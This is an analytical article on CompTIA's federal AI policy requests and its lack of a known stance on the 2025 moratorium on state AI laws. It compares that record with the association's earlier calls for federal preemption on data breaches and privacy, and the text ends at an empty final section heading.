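# CompTIA's federal AI policy positions and its stance on preempting state AI laws

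## What CompTIA is and who has spoken in its name

The Computing Technology Industry Association, or CompTIA, was a US trade association for information technology companies for about four decades. It also sold the exams that many IT technicians take to prove their skills, and the name is best known for those exams. Since January 2025 the name has belonged to a for-profit training company, CompTIA, Inc., while the association continues as the Global Technology Industry Association (GTIA).

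The nonprofit association wrote the 2020 letter on what became the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By the time Congress debated a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, the nonprofit no longer owned the CompTIA name.

### A trade association that lived on exam fees

CompTIA (2018) described its advocacy arm as working for everyone from small IT service firms to large equipment manufacturers and communications companies. Much of the membership came from the channel, the industry's term for the resellers, distributors and service firms that stand between the makers of technology and the businesses that use it. Many of these are managed service providers (MSPs), which run other companies' computers and networks for a fee. Cause IQ's *Program areas at CompTIA*, a profile of the nonprofit's work, lists advocacy as one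 of many member benefits, along with research, networking events and legal templates.

Exam and training sales supported the association's annual budget, as CompTIA acknowledged in *Sale of certification business allows greater focus on IT channel membership* (2024) when it gave those sales up. ITPro's *GTIA charts new course with bold funding model and renewed purpose* put the exam and training business's revenue at $250 million, and by late 2024 CompTIA had awarded more than 3.5 million certifications. Technicians who paid for exams were therefore helping to fund an association whose policy work followed the priorities of member companies, though this caused little trouble for years.

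CompTIA's advocacy arm flew members to Washington to meet their representatives, partly to show that the industry was more than companies like Microsoft and Google, as Channel Insider's *CompTIA Goes to Washington* reported of an early visit. Large companies also took part in its events. At one on Capitol Hill, CompTIA put speakers from IBM, Intel and Qualcomm on a panel about economic prosperity, and David Logsdon, its senior director for new and emerging technologies, moderated another panel, on national security.

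CompTIA also lobbied state governments. When it hired a lobbyist for California, it referred to a "50-state advocacy program". It opposed bills in several states that would have required government contractors to install tracking software on their machines, which it called a threat to privacy and security. As late as January 2020, it was still publishing a yearly list of priorities for state legislation, *2020 State Government Affairs Policy Priorities* (2020).

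Federal law requires lobbyists to register their clients and report every quarter on the subjects they raise. These disclosures list the association's two businesses as separate clients. ProPublica's *Lobbying by CompTIA Member Services, LLC* lists bills on patents, data breaches, 5G security and the taxation of digital goods. The bills in ProPublica's *Lobbying by CompTIA Certifications, LLC* mostly concern cybersecurity and training people to work in it. Neither list includes a bill with artificial intelligence in its title. The lists also omit which side the lobbyists took, so they are evidence only of interest in a subject.

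### Right to repair, and the end of lobbying

CompTIA's lobbying conflicted publicly with its certification business over the right to repair. Right-to-repair laws require manufacturers to give owners and independent repairers the parts, manuals and diagnostic tools they need. In *Right to Repair Is Gaining Ground in 2020* (2020), iFixit expected such bills in 21 states that year. CompTIA lobbied against them while also selling the A+ certificate, a standard qualification for the technicians whose work the bills would have made easier.

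Louis Rossmann, a repair-shop owner with a large YouTube following, drew attention to the association's lobbying, and more than 3,000 people, including technicians with the A+ certificate, signed Rossmann's petition against it. This account comes from US PIRG, a consumer group that campaigns for repair laws, and was reproduced in *Right to Repair Roundup* (Scofield, 2020).

On 3 February 2020 the association permanently withdrew from all lobbying on repair bills. In a two-sentence statement, it attributed the decision to its "overriding commitment to advancing career opportunities" for IT professionals and cited its twenty-odd years of certification and training (CompTIA 2020). It did not mention the petition or endorse repair laws.

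To explain why CompTIA had sided with manufacturers, US PIRG pointed to its 2014 acquisition of the lobbying group TechAmerica, made to gain influence in Washington, and to reports that Apple was a client of that lobbying work. iFixit, which also campaigns for repair laws, wrote that CompTIA had lobbied "seemingly" on Apple's behalf. Neither account documents the arrangement, and both come from opponents, so the Apple connection is best treated as an allegation. CompTIA had a conflict of interest regardless, because its income comes from technicians and it will struggle to lobby against them once they are paying attention.

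Six months later, CompTIA told members by email that it was ending all state and federal lobbying for its "public policy members" and would put the money toward diversity and equal opportunity in the technology workforce. It would keep only an outside lobbying capacity, for major issues facing its "core MSP members". Business of Tech published the email that August in *CompTIA ends their state and federal lobbying efforts* (2020). The email does not connect the decision with the repair dispute, and the timing alone does not establish a connection. But the decision does show that the association put the interests of the small service firms first when it had to choose.

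CompTIA continued to make policy statements after August 2020. In September 2020 CompTIA (2020) submitted a filing to the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, about limits on the telecommunications equipment that contractors may use. The following February CompTIA (2021) joined other trade associations in asking Congress for cybersecurity money, and in July it sent the Senate a letter with a similar request. So a later date alone does not make a policy letter suspect.

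Some lobbying also continued or resumed. Brumidi Group's *Lobbying Registration*, effective 15 December 2022, lists "CompTIA, Inc." as a client of that Washington consulting firm, on "issues relating to trade and cyber security". The sale was still two years away, so the client must have been the association, despite the name on the form. One of the two lobbyists listed, Charles Cooper, had already lobbied for CompTIA Member Services. Hiring an outside firm fits the exception in the 2020 email. The registration does not mention AI.

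What happened after that cannot be established. Web searches turn up no lobbying filings from 2023 to 2026 for the association, GTIA or the for-profit company, but this is weak evidence that none exist, because search engines do not index the official register completely. *Rogers Takes Top Advocacy Post at CompTIA* (O'Dwyer's, June 2019) reported that Cinnamon Rogers, the last known head of public advocacy, had joined from the Telecommunications Industry Association. It is also unknown whether any of the advocacy staff moved to either successor body.

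### The sale and the split

On 4 November 2024 two private equity firms, H.I.G. Capital and Thoma Bravo, announced an agreement to buy the CompTIA brand and its certification and training business. H.I.G. Capital (2024) said that CompTIA would become a for-profit company owned by the two firms and that the nonprofit would separate from it. The firms expected to complete the purchase in early 2025, subject to regulators' approval. The announcement did not include a price.

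In the association's own release the next day, Todd Thibodeaux, then its president and chief executive, stressed that the buyers were acquiring the certification and training business, not the association itself. The nonprofit would keep its volunteer board, member communities, market research, events and cybersecurity programmes. It would invest the proceeds in an endowment and spend the income. CompTIA expected that income to cover its operating costs and to raise its charitable giving from about $5 million a year to more than $20 million.

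The association's new name, GTIA, followed on 9 January 2025. GTIA (2025) said it was the existing membership association, with the same mission and an "exclusive focus" on the IT channel. It had more than 2,000 member companies at the time and more than 2,500 by the time of ITPro's report that year. The buyers had said they would work with Thibodeaux and the existing management. GTIA's board stayed in place and began looking for a new chief executive, and Dan Wensley later took the post.

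Neither side said in its announcement who inherited the policy work. Advocacy is missing from both the association's list of activities it meant to keep and the buyers' account of what they were getting. CompTIA's press releases in 2018 and 2020 described it as a "leading voice and advocate" for the industry, but by November 2024 they described it as a certification and training body. Probably little of the old advocacy operation was left to divide.

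The split also changed whom a statement under the CompTIA name can represent. The association could claim to speak for its members, but CompTIA, Inc. is a business with owners and customers and speaks for itself when it takes a position on federal policy. GTIA has members, but they are channel firms, and its stated focus does not include the large manufacturers that once gave the advocacy arm much of its influence.

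Names in official records don't reliably show which body is meant. The 2022 lobbying form used "CompTIA, Inc." for the nonprofit. CompTIA's *Form 5500* (2025), a pension plan filing from October 2025, still uses the association's old legal name nine months after the change. It lists an address in Oakbrook Terrace, Illinois, the town from which GTIA announced its new name. CalMatters' *California Computing Technology Industry Association*, a page in a database of state lobbying, groups CompTIA with CTIA, the wireless industry's association, which has a similar acronym but is a different group.

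### How a trade group makes its requests

A request for information (RFI) is a federal agency's public call for written comments before it acts. The agency publishes questions and a deadline, and anyone may reply. It need not follow or answer the comments it receives. An RFI response is still among the best evidence of what an organisation wants, because it is dated and states the organisation's requests in its own words. These responses generally do not count as lobbying contacts under federal disclosure law, so a group can file them for years without appearing in the lobbying register.

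In April 2020, CompTIA (2020) joined more than 470 companies and associations in a letter urging President Trump to delay the collection of import duties. Signing a coalition letter like this shows that the association accepted the request, but not that it wrote any of the text or cared about the matter as much as the organisers did. A letter that a group sends alone, like the one CompTIA (2021) sent to the Senate about cybersecurity funding, is better evidence of its own priorities.

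Report language is the text that congressional committees publish alongside a spending bill. The bill sets the amounts. In the report, the committee explains how it expects agencies to use the money, and may direct an agency to start a project or study a question. Report language is not law, but agencies usually comply because the same committees will decide their budgets again the next year. It is attractive to trade groups because a sentence in a report can get an agency to act without Congress passing a separate law on the subject.

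Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, which the Constitution makes supreme where the two conflict. Preemption is express when Congress writes it into the statute. For example, federal law specifies what the nutrition panel on a cereal box must contain and forbids states to require a different one, so the manufacturer can sell the same box in every state. Preemption is implied when the statute contains no such ban but a court concludes that the state rule must still give way. If Congress had not mentioned the states and one of them required a panel that federal rules prohibit, no manufacturer could obey both, so the federal rules would prevail. Courts also find implied preemption where a state rule obstructs the purpose of a federal law, or where federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves states no room to regulate.

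Congress can also block state laws and set no federal rule in their place. The Permanent Internet Tax Freedom Act, one of the bills on the CompTIA Member Services list, would have barred states from taxing internet access and imposed no federal tax instead. The 2025 moratorium proposal would have barred them from enforcing AI-specific laws in much the same way.

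## What CompTIA has asked of Congress, NIST and the White House on AI

Almost all of CompTIA's known requests to the federal government on AI date from 2018 to 2022, when the nonprofit association still used the name. Most concern government use of AI and the supply of trained workers. The association's only known request about managing AI's risks came in a June 2020 letter it signed with four other trade groups.

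### Congress: two bills, a panel and a white paper

In September 2018 Senators Brian Schatz, Cory Gardner, Rob Portman and Kamala Harris introduced the AI in Government Act, intended to get federal agencies to use more AI. CompTIA (2018) backed it on 27 September in its own statement from Elizabeth Hyman, its executive vice president for public advocacy. Hyman liked that the bill called for a federal strategy on investing in and using AI, which would spur agencies to explore the technology. The bill would also bring industry and government together to discuss what AI could do and what problems it raised. The bill was easy for a technology trade association to support, since agencies that use more AI will buy much of it from technology companies. The statement did not discuss rules for AI in the private sector.

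The following June, the association and the House AI Caucus, a group of representatives interested in AI, arranged a panel on Capitol Hill. CompTIA (2019) titled it a discussion of AI's benefits and challenges, but said the speakers would "highlight the economic and social benefits" of wide adoption. The caucus's chairs, Jerry McNerney and Pete Olson, were due to open the event. The panellists were an Intel employee, a Dell EMC employee and a professor at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine. The announcement contained no request to Congress, and co-hosting the event did not commit either host to the other's views.

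CompTIA set out its requests in a 2019 white paper, *Creating a 21st Century Workforce*, the first in what it called a series on AI. The paper starts from a shortage of workers trained in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), which CompTIA thought AI could make worse. CompTIA cited one estimate that nearly 70 percent of the US workforce was at high risk of being affected by AI, another that put the figure at about one job in ten, and a third that AI would create 58 million jobs. It concluded only that workers would need preparation whichever estimate proved right.

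The recommendations on immigration were the most specific. CompTIA wanted more employment-based green cards for STEM graduates, with no annual limit per country, and a new visa for foreign entrepreneurs. It also wanted Congress to replace the fixed cap on H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers temporarily, with a limit that would change with demand. The cap was 85,000 a year, and applications had reached it within days in each of the previous five years.

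On education, CompTIA asked for public investment in STEM teaching from early childhood through university, with more of it going to underrepresented communities, and for more mentorships and internships. It complained that too many policymakers treated computer science as the whole of STEM, and pointed out that support jobs, whose technicians take CompTIA's exams, were among the fastest-growing STEM occupations.

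CompTIA's commercial interest is plainer in its workforce recommendations. It sells certifications, and it urged policymakers to promote apprenticeships and "industry-recognized certifications" as alternatives to a four-year degree. It cited research by the Strada Education Network, which found that adults without degrees who held such credentials were almost 10 percent more likely to work full-time than those without them and, in technology, earned about $20,000 more. The comparison doesn't show that the credentials caused the difference, because people who finish a certification may already have had better prospects. CompTIA may well have been right that many technology jobs don't need a degree.

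Some of the paper's other evidence is poor. To show that the United States was falling behind, CompTIA said that 0.84 percent of American college graduates had STEM degrees, compared with 6.05 percent in China. The American figure is too low to be credible. CompTIA most likely divided a single year's STEM graduates by everyone in the country who holds a degree.

Little in the white paper is specific to AI. Its recommendations would still make sense without any mention of AI, because they address a worker shortage that CompTIA had been describing since at least 2017.

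The association also backed specific bills on training. *Artificial intelligence skills are key* (2020), a post on an anonymous blog, appears to reproduce a CompTIA article written soon after the caucus panel. It lists the CHANCE in Tech Act and the Cyber Ready Workforce Act as "CompTIA-backed legislation" that would help establish technology apprenticeships. The blog is a weak source, but the post repeats the white paper's proposals on visas and schools, including one sentence word for word, so CompTIA probably wrote the original.

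CompTIA's last known statement on a federal AI bill came nearly two years after it told members it was ending most of its lobbying. On 15 June 2022, CompTIA (2022) announced that it had written to the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee in support of the 2023 National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly bill that sets defence policy. The letter covered several provisions, including "consideration of" H.R. 7811, the Artificial Intelligence for National Security Act. CompTIA named no co-signers and gave no reasons in the announcement, which is evidence of little more than that it wanted the committee to consider the bill.

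Web searches turn up no later statement on a federal AI bill from the association, GTIA or CompTIA, Inc., and no testimony to Congress on AI between 2023 and 2026. However, such searches can easily miss a short letter to a committee, as the 2022 example suggests.

### NIST: the letter of June 2020

The request with the largest result behind it went to Congress but concerned NIST. On 1 June 2020 five trade groups wrote to José Serrano and Robert Aderholt, the chairman and the senior minority member of the House subcommittee that handles NIST's budget. The signatories, in a copy published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020), were:

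- BSA | The Software Alliance, which represents business software companies
- the Chamber's own Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC)
- CompTIA
- the Consumer Technology Association (CTA)
- the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI)

The groups wanted the committee to use report language (its written instructions to agencies) to direct NIST to start work on an AI risk management framework. They cited proposals by Representatives Brenda Lawrence and Will Hurd as models for that language.

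A risk management framework is a procedure for finding, measuring and reducing the harms a system could cause. It does not list forbidden products. A lender that scores loan applications with AI might check its data for bias before building the system, test it before release and keep looking for errors once it is scoring real applicants. This is roughly what the groups meant by an approach that "extends throughout an AI system's lifecycle".

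The signatories said AI had benefits, such as higher crop yields and shorter hospital waits, but acknowledged that it could cause serious harm where it affects people's access to credit, housing or employment. A system might fail unexpectedly, produce biased results or lack safeguards to hold anyone accountable. Because these risks differ by application, the groups argued, no single technical or policy solution would fit them all, and organisations needed a way to manage risk in their own systems. They said NIST, which had already written frameworks of this kind for cybersecurity and privacy, should write the AI framework in close collaboration with industry and other interested parties.

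The groups specified that the framework should be voluntary. Differing risks do not require this, because Congress could write separate binding rules for lending and hiring. They argued that voluntary guidance would be "pro-innovation" and would agree with positions the US government had already taken, including its support for the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They did not try to show that companies would follow the guidance closely enough to prevent the harms the groups had listed.

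Some US trading partners were then considering their own AI policies, and the groups also expected a framework with NIST's reputation behind it to influence them, to the benefit of the United States. This would help the groups' members, since a company that sells in many countries would prefer foreign rules that resemble the guidance it follows at home.

In the letter, the groups asked a funding committee to give one agency a task. They did not ask Congress to rule out binding federal or state law, so the letter is not a stand against all AI regulation.

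It is unknown how much CompTIA contributed to the letter. CompTIA (2020) announced it in a single sentence, saying it had joined "other leading technology groups". BSA (2020) summarised the argument over several paragraphs and kept the letter among its own policy filings. That doesn't establish that BSA wrote the letter, but nothing indicates that CompTIA did.

### From the letter to the AI RMF

On 8 September 2020 a group of trade associations wrote to the House and Senate Armed Services Committees to make the request for a different bill, that year's defence authorisation bill. They asked for provisions like those of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, one of which directed NIST to begin developing an AI risk management framework with industry. The copy published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020) carries the names of BSA, ITI, C_TEC and TechNet, another technology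 trade group, but CompTIA did not sign.

CompTIA may not have signed in September because its email to members about ending its lobbying had become public only weeks earlier. But CTA, which had signed in June, did not sign in September either, so the reason may simply be that the organisers were different. CompTIA was still active in Washington that month, when it submitted a filing on telecommunications equipment.

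Congress passed the initiative act as part of the defence bill. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal law, lists it in the notes to the US Code as the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST's instruction was now in a statute rather than in report language. NIST asked for public comment in the summer of 2021, circulated two drafts in 2022 and published the AI RMF in January 2023. The framework was voluntary, as the five groups had wanted. NIST had also said it would develop the framework through a "consensus-driven, open, and collaborative process", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

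CompTIA got the framework it had asked for, but crediting CompTIA with the result would be too generous. Members of Congress had already proposed the idea when the five groups wrote, and CompTIA did not sign the later letter requesting the provision by name.

CompTIA seems to have taken no public part in drafting the framework either. It is not among the 106 entries in NIST's *Comments Received for RFI on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, which covers the 2021 request for information. It is also missing from NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) and *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework*, and from the list of comments NIST took in early 2024 on its assignments under President Biden's executive order on AI, which included work on generative AI. The other four signatories of the June 2020 letter appear on all four lists.

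CTIA, which is on all four lists, and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which is on the 2024 list, have names similar to CompTIA's but are separate organizations.

CompTIA's absence from a list shows that it did not file a comment under its own name in that round, but not that it had lost interest in the framework or come to oppose it. CompTIA staff could also have attended NIST's public workshops, which would not appear in the comment lists. Some larger companies with employees on an AI council that CompTIA ran filed their own comments. Google and Workday commented on the 2021 request and both drafts, and Intel commented on the second draft.

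The four lists also leave out some of NIST's consultations. The agency ran two on AI standards in 2019, one on a concept paper for the framework in late 2021 and another in 2024 on a companion document for generative AI. CompTIA may have commented in any of these. But four groups that signed the letter later commented in all four rounds that the lists cover, and CompTIA commented in none of them. The simplest explanation is that the framework mattered more to those groups than to CompTIA. That would fit with CompTIA's decision, made shortly before, to concentrate on small IT service firms.

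### The White House

CompTIA's dealings with the White House have mostly been promises about training. During the first Trump administration, its chief executive, Todd Thibodeaux, signed the Pledge to America's Workers, committing CompTIA to certify 625,000 people. In January 2024 the association made commitments in support of the Biden administration's cybersecurity workforce strategy. At the time, it said its CompTIA Spark programme aimed to reach a million students by 2030. Neither the pledge nor the 2024 commitments were chiefly about AI.

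Michael Kratsios, then a technology adviser to the president, attended the meeting where Thibodeaux signed the first pledge. By 2025 Kratsios was director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which was drafting the second Trump administration's AI Action Plan. OSTP published a request for information on 6 February 2025 and accepted comments until 15 March. According to the White House (2025), the comments covered topics from chip manufacturing to workforce training, which had been CompTIA's main subject for years. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, has posted 10,068 responses.

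Web searches found no filing by CompTIA, Inc. or GTIA among the Action Plan comments, although they cannot rule one out in a collection of that size. They also found none from either body in NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, which holds the replies to a call that spring on the government's AI research plan. It is unclear whether either body answered OSTP's later request on regulatory reform. The Action Plan request came within weeks of the association's change of name, and perhaps neither organisation had anyone assigned to answer it.

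The administration released the plan on 23 July 2025. The House Science Committee (2026) wrote that the plan incorporated feedback from the public comments. *AI in every home*, an analysis by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, looked at 755 comments from organisations and listed AI literacy and support for workers among the trends the plan reflected. CompTIA had asked for similar things in 2019. Without a filing, though, neither successor body can be credited with any part of the plan.

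### AI training since the sale

On 9 July 2025 CompTIA, Inc. (2025) welcomed a provision of H.R. 1, that year's budget law, that widened the use of 529 plans, the tax-advantaged accounts in which American families save for education. The change let families spend the money on a range of accredited training and credential programmes outside degree courses. Thibodeaux, now chief executive of the company, called it "an important step" towards affordable routes into technology jobs.

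Thibodeaux was praising a law that makes it cheaper for families to buy what the company sells. CompTIA, Inc. itself made the connection, pointing out that the American National Standards Institute accredits its certifications and promising its training partners a marketing toolkit aimed at parents and students. It also cited its own survey, in which 97 percent of human resources executives recognised the importance of validating skills through certification. The company's approval is poor evidence of the policy's merits, because it stood to gain whether or not the training was worth the price. That doesn't make the policy a bad one, and some families will surely use the accounts for training that suits them better than a degree.

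The statement expressed approval of the bill after it had passed, and did not mention AI. The company has since built up a line of AI training, to which the same incentive applies. CompTIA, Inc. (2025) released AI Prompting Essentials, a course for workers in almost any job, in August 2025, and followed it in June 2026 with AI Fundamentals, a course and credential for students. If Congress or a state paid for AI training, the company would be well placed to supply it.

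CompTIA, Inc. has made no known specific request to the US government for money or legislation on AI training. It came closest in March 2025, when one of its senior managers urged investment in British workers' skills at a London conference for government leaders. In the United States, the company has worked through partners. In August 2026, it and Opportunity Hub (OHUB) announced a plan to reach one million Americans with AI training by 2030. They presented the plan as a response to a national push for workers who can use AI, but it is their own programme and includes no request to the federal government.

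The company had also not joined the White House's main appeal to business on AI education by the autumn of 2025. The Pledge to America's Youth, as the White House (2025) described it that June, commits signers to provide money, teaching materials, technology or expertise over four years. The White House's *Pledge to America's Youth* (2025) lists BSA, CTA, ITI and many companies that sell training as signers as of 8 September, but not CompTIA, Inc. or GTIA. Thibodeaux had gone to the White House to sign the earlier pledge on behalf of the nonprofit. The for-profit company may have had business reasons to stay out of this one, or may have signed later.

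## Where CompTIA stands on overriding state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to that year's budget bill. There is no known statement from CompTIA, Inc. or GTIA on the moratorium or the proposals that followed. The available evidence dates from 2013 to 2018, when the association repeatedly asked Congress to override state laws on data breaches and privacy, each time with a federal law to replace them.

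### What the moratorium would have done

In a letter to members of Congress, the lobby group NAIA quoted the House text, under which no state or local government could "enforce any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years from enactment. The last term is broad enough to cover software that scores loan applications or sorts job candidates. States could have kept their AI statutes, but they could not have punished anyone for breaking them.

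The moratorium's text made an exception for laws "imposed under Federal law". It also seems to have spared neutral laws of general application, according to *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort to Block State AI* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Kelley Drye. A state could have kept enforcing its fraud statute, for instance, because the statute applies whether the swindler uses a chatbot or a telephone. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted at least 200 state laws that the moratorium would have blocked, from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

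The Senate's last version of the moratorium on state AI laws cut its term to five years. On 1 July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to strike it from the budget bill. The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank that opposed the moratorium, attributed the defeat to vague wording that reached further than Senator Ted Cruz's team publicly claimed, and to the convoluted changes needed to fit the measure into a budget bill, which Senate rules largely limit to fiscal provisions. Despite the lopsided vote, House leaders were considering preemption again by November.

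### No known statement from either successor

Web searches find no statement from CompTIA, Inc. or GTIA for or against the moratorium, and no federal lobbying filing by either. A search can miss a letter, but trade groups usually publish their positions on a bill like this one to influence the vote, and several did so that summer.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) published a coalition letter in June supporting the moratorium's ten-year term. The sources found so far don't show whether CompTIA, Inc. or GTIA signed it. TECNA, the Technology Councils of North America, backed the moratorium in its own statement. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), which had signed the 2020 letter on NIST's framework alongside CompTIA, also backed it, but neither group was speaking for CompTIA.

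A CalMatters database entry for the "California Computing Technology Industry Association" lists it as "against" AB 1018, a California bill on automated decision systems, but the entry combines CompTIA with the wireless group CTIA. It also lists support for bills against metal theft, a problem for companies that own a lot of cable. The opposition to AB 1018 therefore probably came from CTIA, and the entry is not reliable evidence of CompTIA's position.

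The two successors most likely stayed silent because they had little reason to comment and few staff to do so. CompTIA, Inc. sells courses and exams, which few state AI laws affect. GTIA's members have more at stake, since many are small firms that set up software for customers and some work in several states. But GTIA had narrowed its mission to the IT channel only months before, and it may not have seen the moratorium as part of that mission.

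### What the association asked for on data breaches and privacy

Data breach laws tell a company whom it must notify after someone steals its customers' information. On 18 July 2013 the association's chief legal officer, Dan Liutikas, told a House subcommittee that there were 46 such laws, counting the District of Columbia's. No two were exactly alike and many conflicted. As CompTIA (2013) summarised the testimony, a small IT firm thinking of expanding into another state first had to work out that state's rules. Liutikas wanted a national framework that "supersedes state data breach laws", a phrase quoted in American Banker's *Do We Need a National Data Breach Law?*

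Elizabeth Hyman, who then ran CompTIA's public advocacy, argued on 27 January 2015 that a federal data breach law must not leave states free to add to it and so become "the 48th standard". Forty-seven states already had breach laws, and legislators in seven states had introduced 17 more bills in the first two weeks of the year. In her testimony, printed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *What Are the Elements of Sound Data Breach Legislation?* (2016), Hyman also said companies should have to notify customers only when someone had accessed their data and was likely to use it harmfully. She wanted Congress to ban private lawsuits over notification.

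Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor on the same panel, pointed out that a federal law with such terms, requiring a showing of harm before notification, would leave many or most Americans with less protection than they already had. So the association was asking for a federal law to replace the states' laws, and would have accepted one weaker than some of them.

Later that year the committee approved a breach bill by 29 votes to 20. In *Data Breach Bill Advances to House Floor*, CompTIA promised to work to keep "the federal preemption we strongly support". It did not yet support the bill itself. One objection was that a state attorney general could still sue a company that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already pursuing.

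On 26 September 2018, after a Senate hearing, CompTIA (2018) called for federal privacy rules but did not mention overriding state laws. It asked for preemption on 9 November, in comments it filed alone with the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (CompTIA, 2018). California had passed its Consumer Privacy Act that June. CompTIA warned that companies might soon face "a patchwork of state privacy laws" and asked Congress for "a preemptive national law".

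CompTIA asked for a federal privacy law with substantive requirements. It complained that the FTC could punish a company for breaking its own privacy promises, but that no law required the company to make any. It wanted Congress to set the outcomes companies had to achieve, such as security and openness about how they use data, and to let the FTC penalise those that failed. Companies would choose their own methods, and existing federal laws on medical and financial privacy would stay as they were.

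In January 2022 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) published the next big request of this kind, a coalition letter calling for "one single national standard" on privacy. CTA and TechNet signed it, but CompTIA did not. CompTIA had given up most of its lobbying by then, so its absence is weak evidence that it had changed its mind.

### Three positions on one Colorado law

None of those statements concerned AI, and even a group that complains about state AI laws may want any of several things. It may oppose one state's bill, want Congress to replace the states' laws with a national standard, or want Congress to stop states from enforcing their laws before a national standard exists, as the 2025 moratorium would have done.

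Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024. It set rules for developers and users of AI to prevent discrimination in important decisions, including those on jobs, loans, housing and insurance, according to Complete Colorado's *Tech policy coalition urges pause, changes to Colorado AI law* (2025). Legislators later postponed the law to the end of June 2026, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) welcomed the delay.

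Groups that oppose Colorado's SB24-205 want the state to drop or change it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Jared Polis for a veto on 7 May 2024, complaining that legislators had rushed the bill and had not analysed where existing law fell short. A veto would have blocked the bill's new duties in Colorado, but Utah could still have passed an identical law. Other industry groups wrote to Polis on 24 May, after he signed the bill, in a letter published as AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024). It is not established whether CompTIA joined them.

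Under a national standard, Congress would write its own rule on AI and lending, which would override Colorado's. The bank would follow the same rule in Denver as everywhere else. A rejected applicant would have the protection Congress chose, which might be stronger or weaker than Colorado's.

Under a moratorium, Colorado could not enforce its Act against the bank, and no federal AI rule would replace it. The applicant would have to rely on general anti-discrimination laws, most of which were written without AI in mind.

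Others openly supported stopping the states first and writing federal rules afterwards, though their positions are not evidence of CompTIA's view. On 24 June 2025, CTA urged the Senate's leaders to keep the ten-year moratorium, partly to give Congress "the space" to establish a national framework (CTA, 2025). More surprisingly, Governor Polis's spokesman said Polis was generally supportive of a moratorium that would give Congress time to find "a true 50-state solution", as reported in IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*.

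CompTIA's record doesn't show that it took any of these positions on AI laws. It did oppose individual state bills on other subjects, including right-to-repair bills and bills that would have put tracking software on contractors' computers, which it called "an outdated means of billing verification". It also wanted national standards for data breaches and privacy. There is no evidence that it ever asked Congress to stop states from enforcing their laws while Congress worked out a federal replacement. The closest example is the internet tax bill in its lobbying disclosures, which don't show whether CompTIA supported or opposed the bill.

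The association of 2018 would probably have asked for a national standard if it had faced a wave of state AI laws. That guess doesn't extend to CompTIA, Inc., which has no members to represent, and it is weak even for GTIA, whose priorities have changed.

### The patchwork argument and the states' replies

The case for preemption in AI is much the same as the one Liutikas and Hyman made about data breaches. It starts from the claim that state laws are multiplying and inconsistent. TechNet (2024) was tracking 473 state AI bills by the end of October 2024, up from 69 in 2023. Many bills never become law, so Public Citizen's count of 200 laws is a better measure of what companies face. Even that count is too high for most companies, since laws on deepfakes and laws on self-driving cars rarely apply to the same company.

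States reply that they can respond to new harms faster than Congress can, and that their laws vary somewhat as a result. The National Conference of State Legislatures says in its *Technology and Communications 2025 Summit Policy Book* (2025) that preemption would keep states from acting "swiftly and responsively as technology evolves". Hartzog made a related argument against Hyman's proposal in 2015, saying that it was too early to stop states from experimenting because nobody yet knew the best way to regulate data security. That reasoning seems to apply at least as well to AI.

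The next claim is that conflicting laws cost companies more than they are worth and hurt small firms most. Hyman said that small IT companies often had no in-house staff to follow every state's rules and had to pay outside lawyers or rely on insurers. In its 2025 letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce reported that 25 percent of small business owners were not using AI tools because of legal or compliance concerns. That figure doesn't measure compliance costs, and some of those owners may have been worried about copyright or federal law.

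Hartzog thought the burden was overstated because businesses comply with 50 sets of state laws all the time and the breach laws were more alike than different. Representative Frank Pallone added at the same hearing that national companies often just follow the strictest state's law, which protects customers everywhere. Supporters of preemption object to this. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* warned that a few states could end up setting "de facto national standards". If that is right, companies don't really have to work with fifty different sets of rules, and the stronger objection is that voters in Ohio have no say over legislators in California.

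States also reply that their AI laws provide benefits in return for the costs. In a letter opposing the moratorium, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) warned that a federal override would invalidate state laws that protect people from high-impact uses of AI. Forty state attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law, also opposed the moratorium. To answer these objections, supporters of preemption would have to show that a federal rule could protect people equally well at a lower cost.

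The last step in the argument is that Congress should displace state laws. The states ask what would replace them. NCLC pointed out that Congress had failed to enact comprehensive AI protections, and NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, wrote that states "have not had the luxury of waiting for federal action". This is a strong objection to a moratorium, but a much weaker one to the kind of law CompTIA wanted in 2015 and 2018, which would have set a federal rule and preempted state laws at the same time.

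CTA answered that a moratorium would give Congress time, but the history of data breach legislation is a discouraging precedent. Congress never enacted the 2015 bill, and ten years after Liutikas testified there was still no general federal law on breach notification. If Congress had suspended the state laws in 2013 while it worked on a replacement, many people whose data was stolen would have had no right to be told. Congress may also need state laws to prompt it to act at all. It often responds to the states by borrowing from what they have built, according to the law firm K&L Gates' briefing *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026).

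### Preemption proposals since the moratorium

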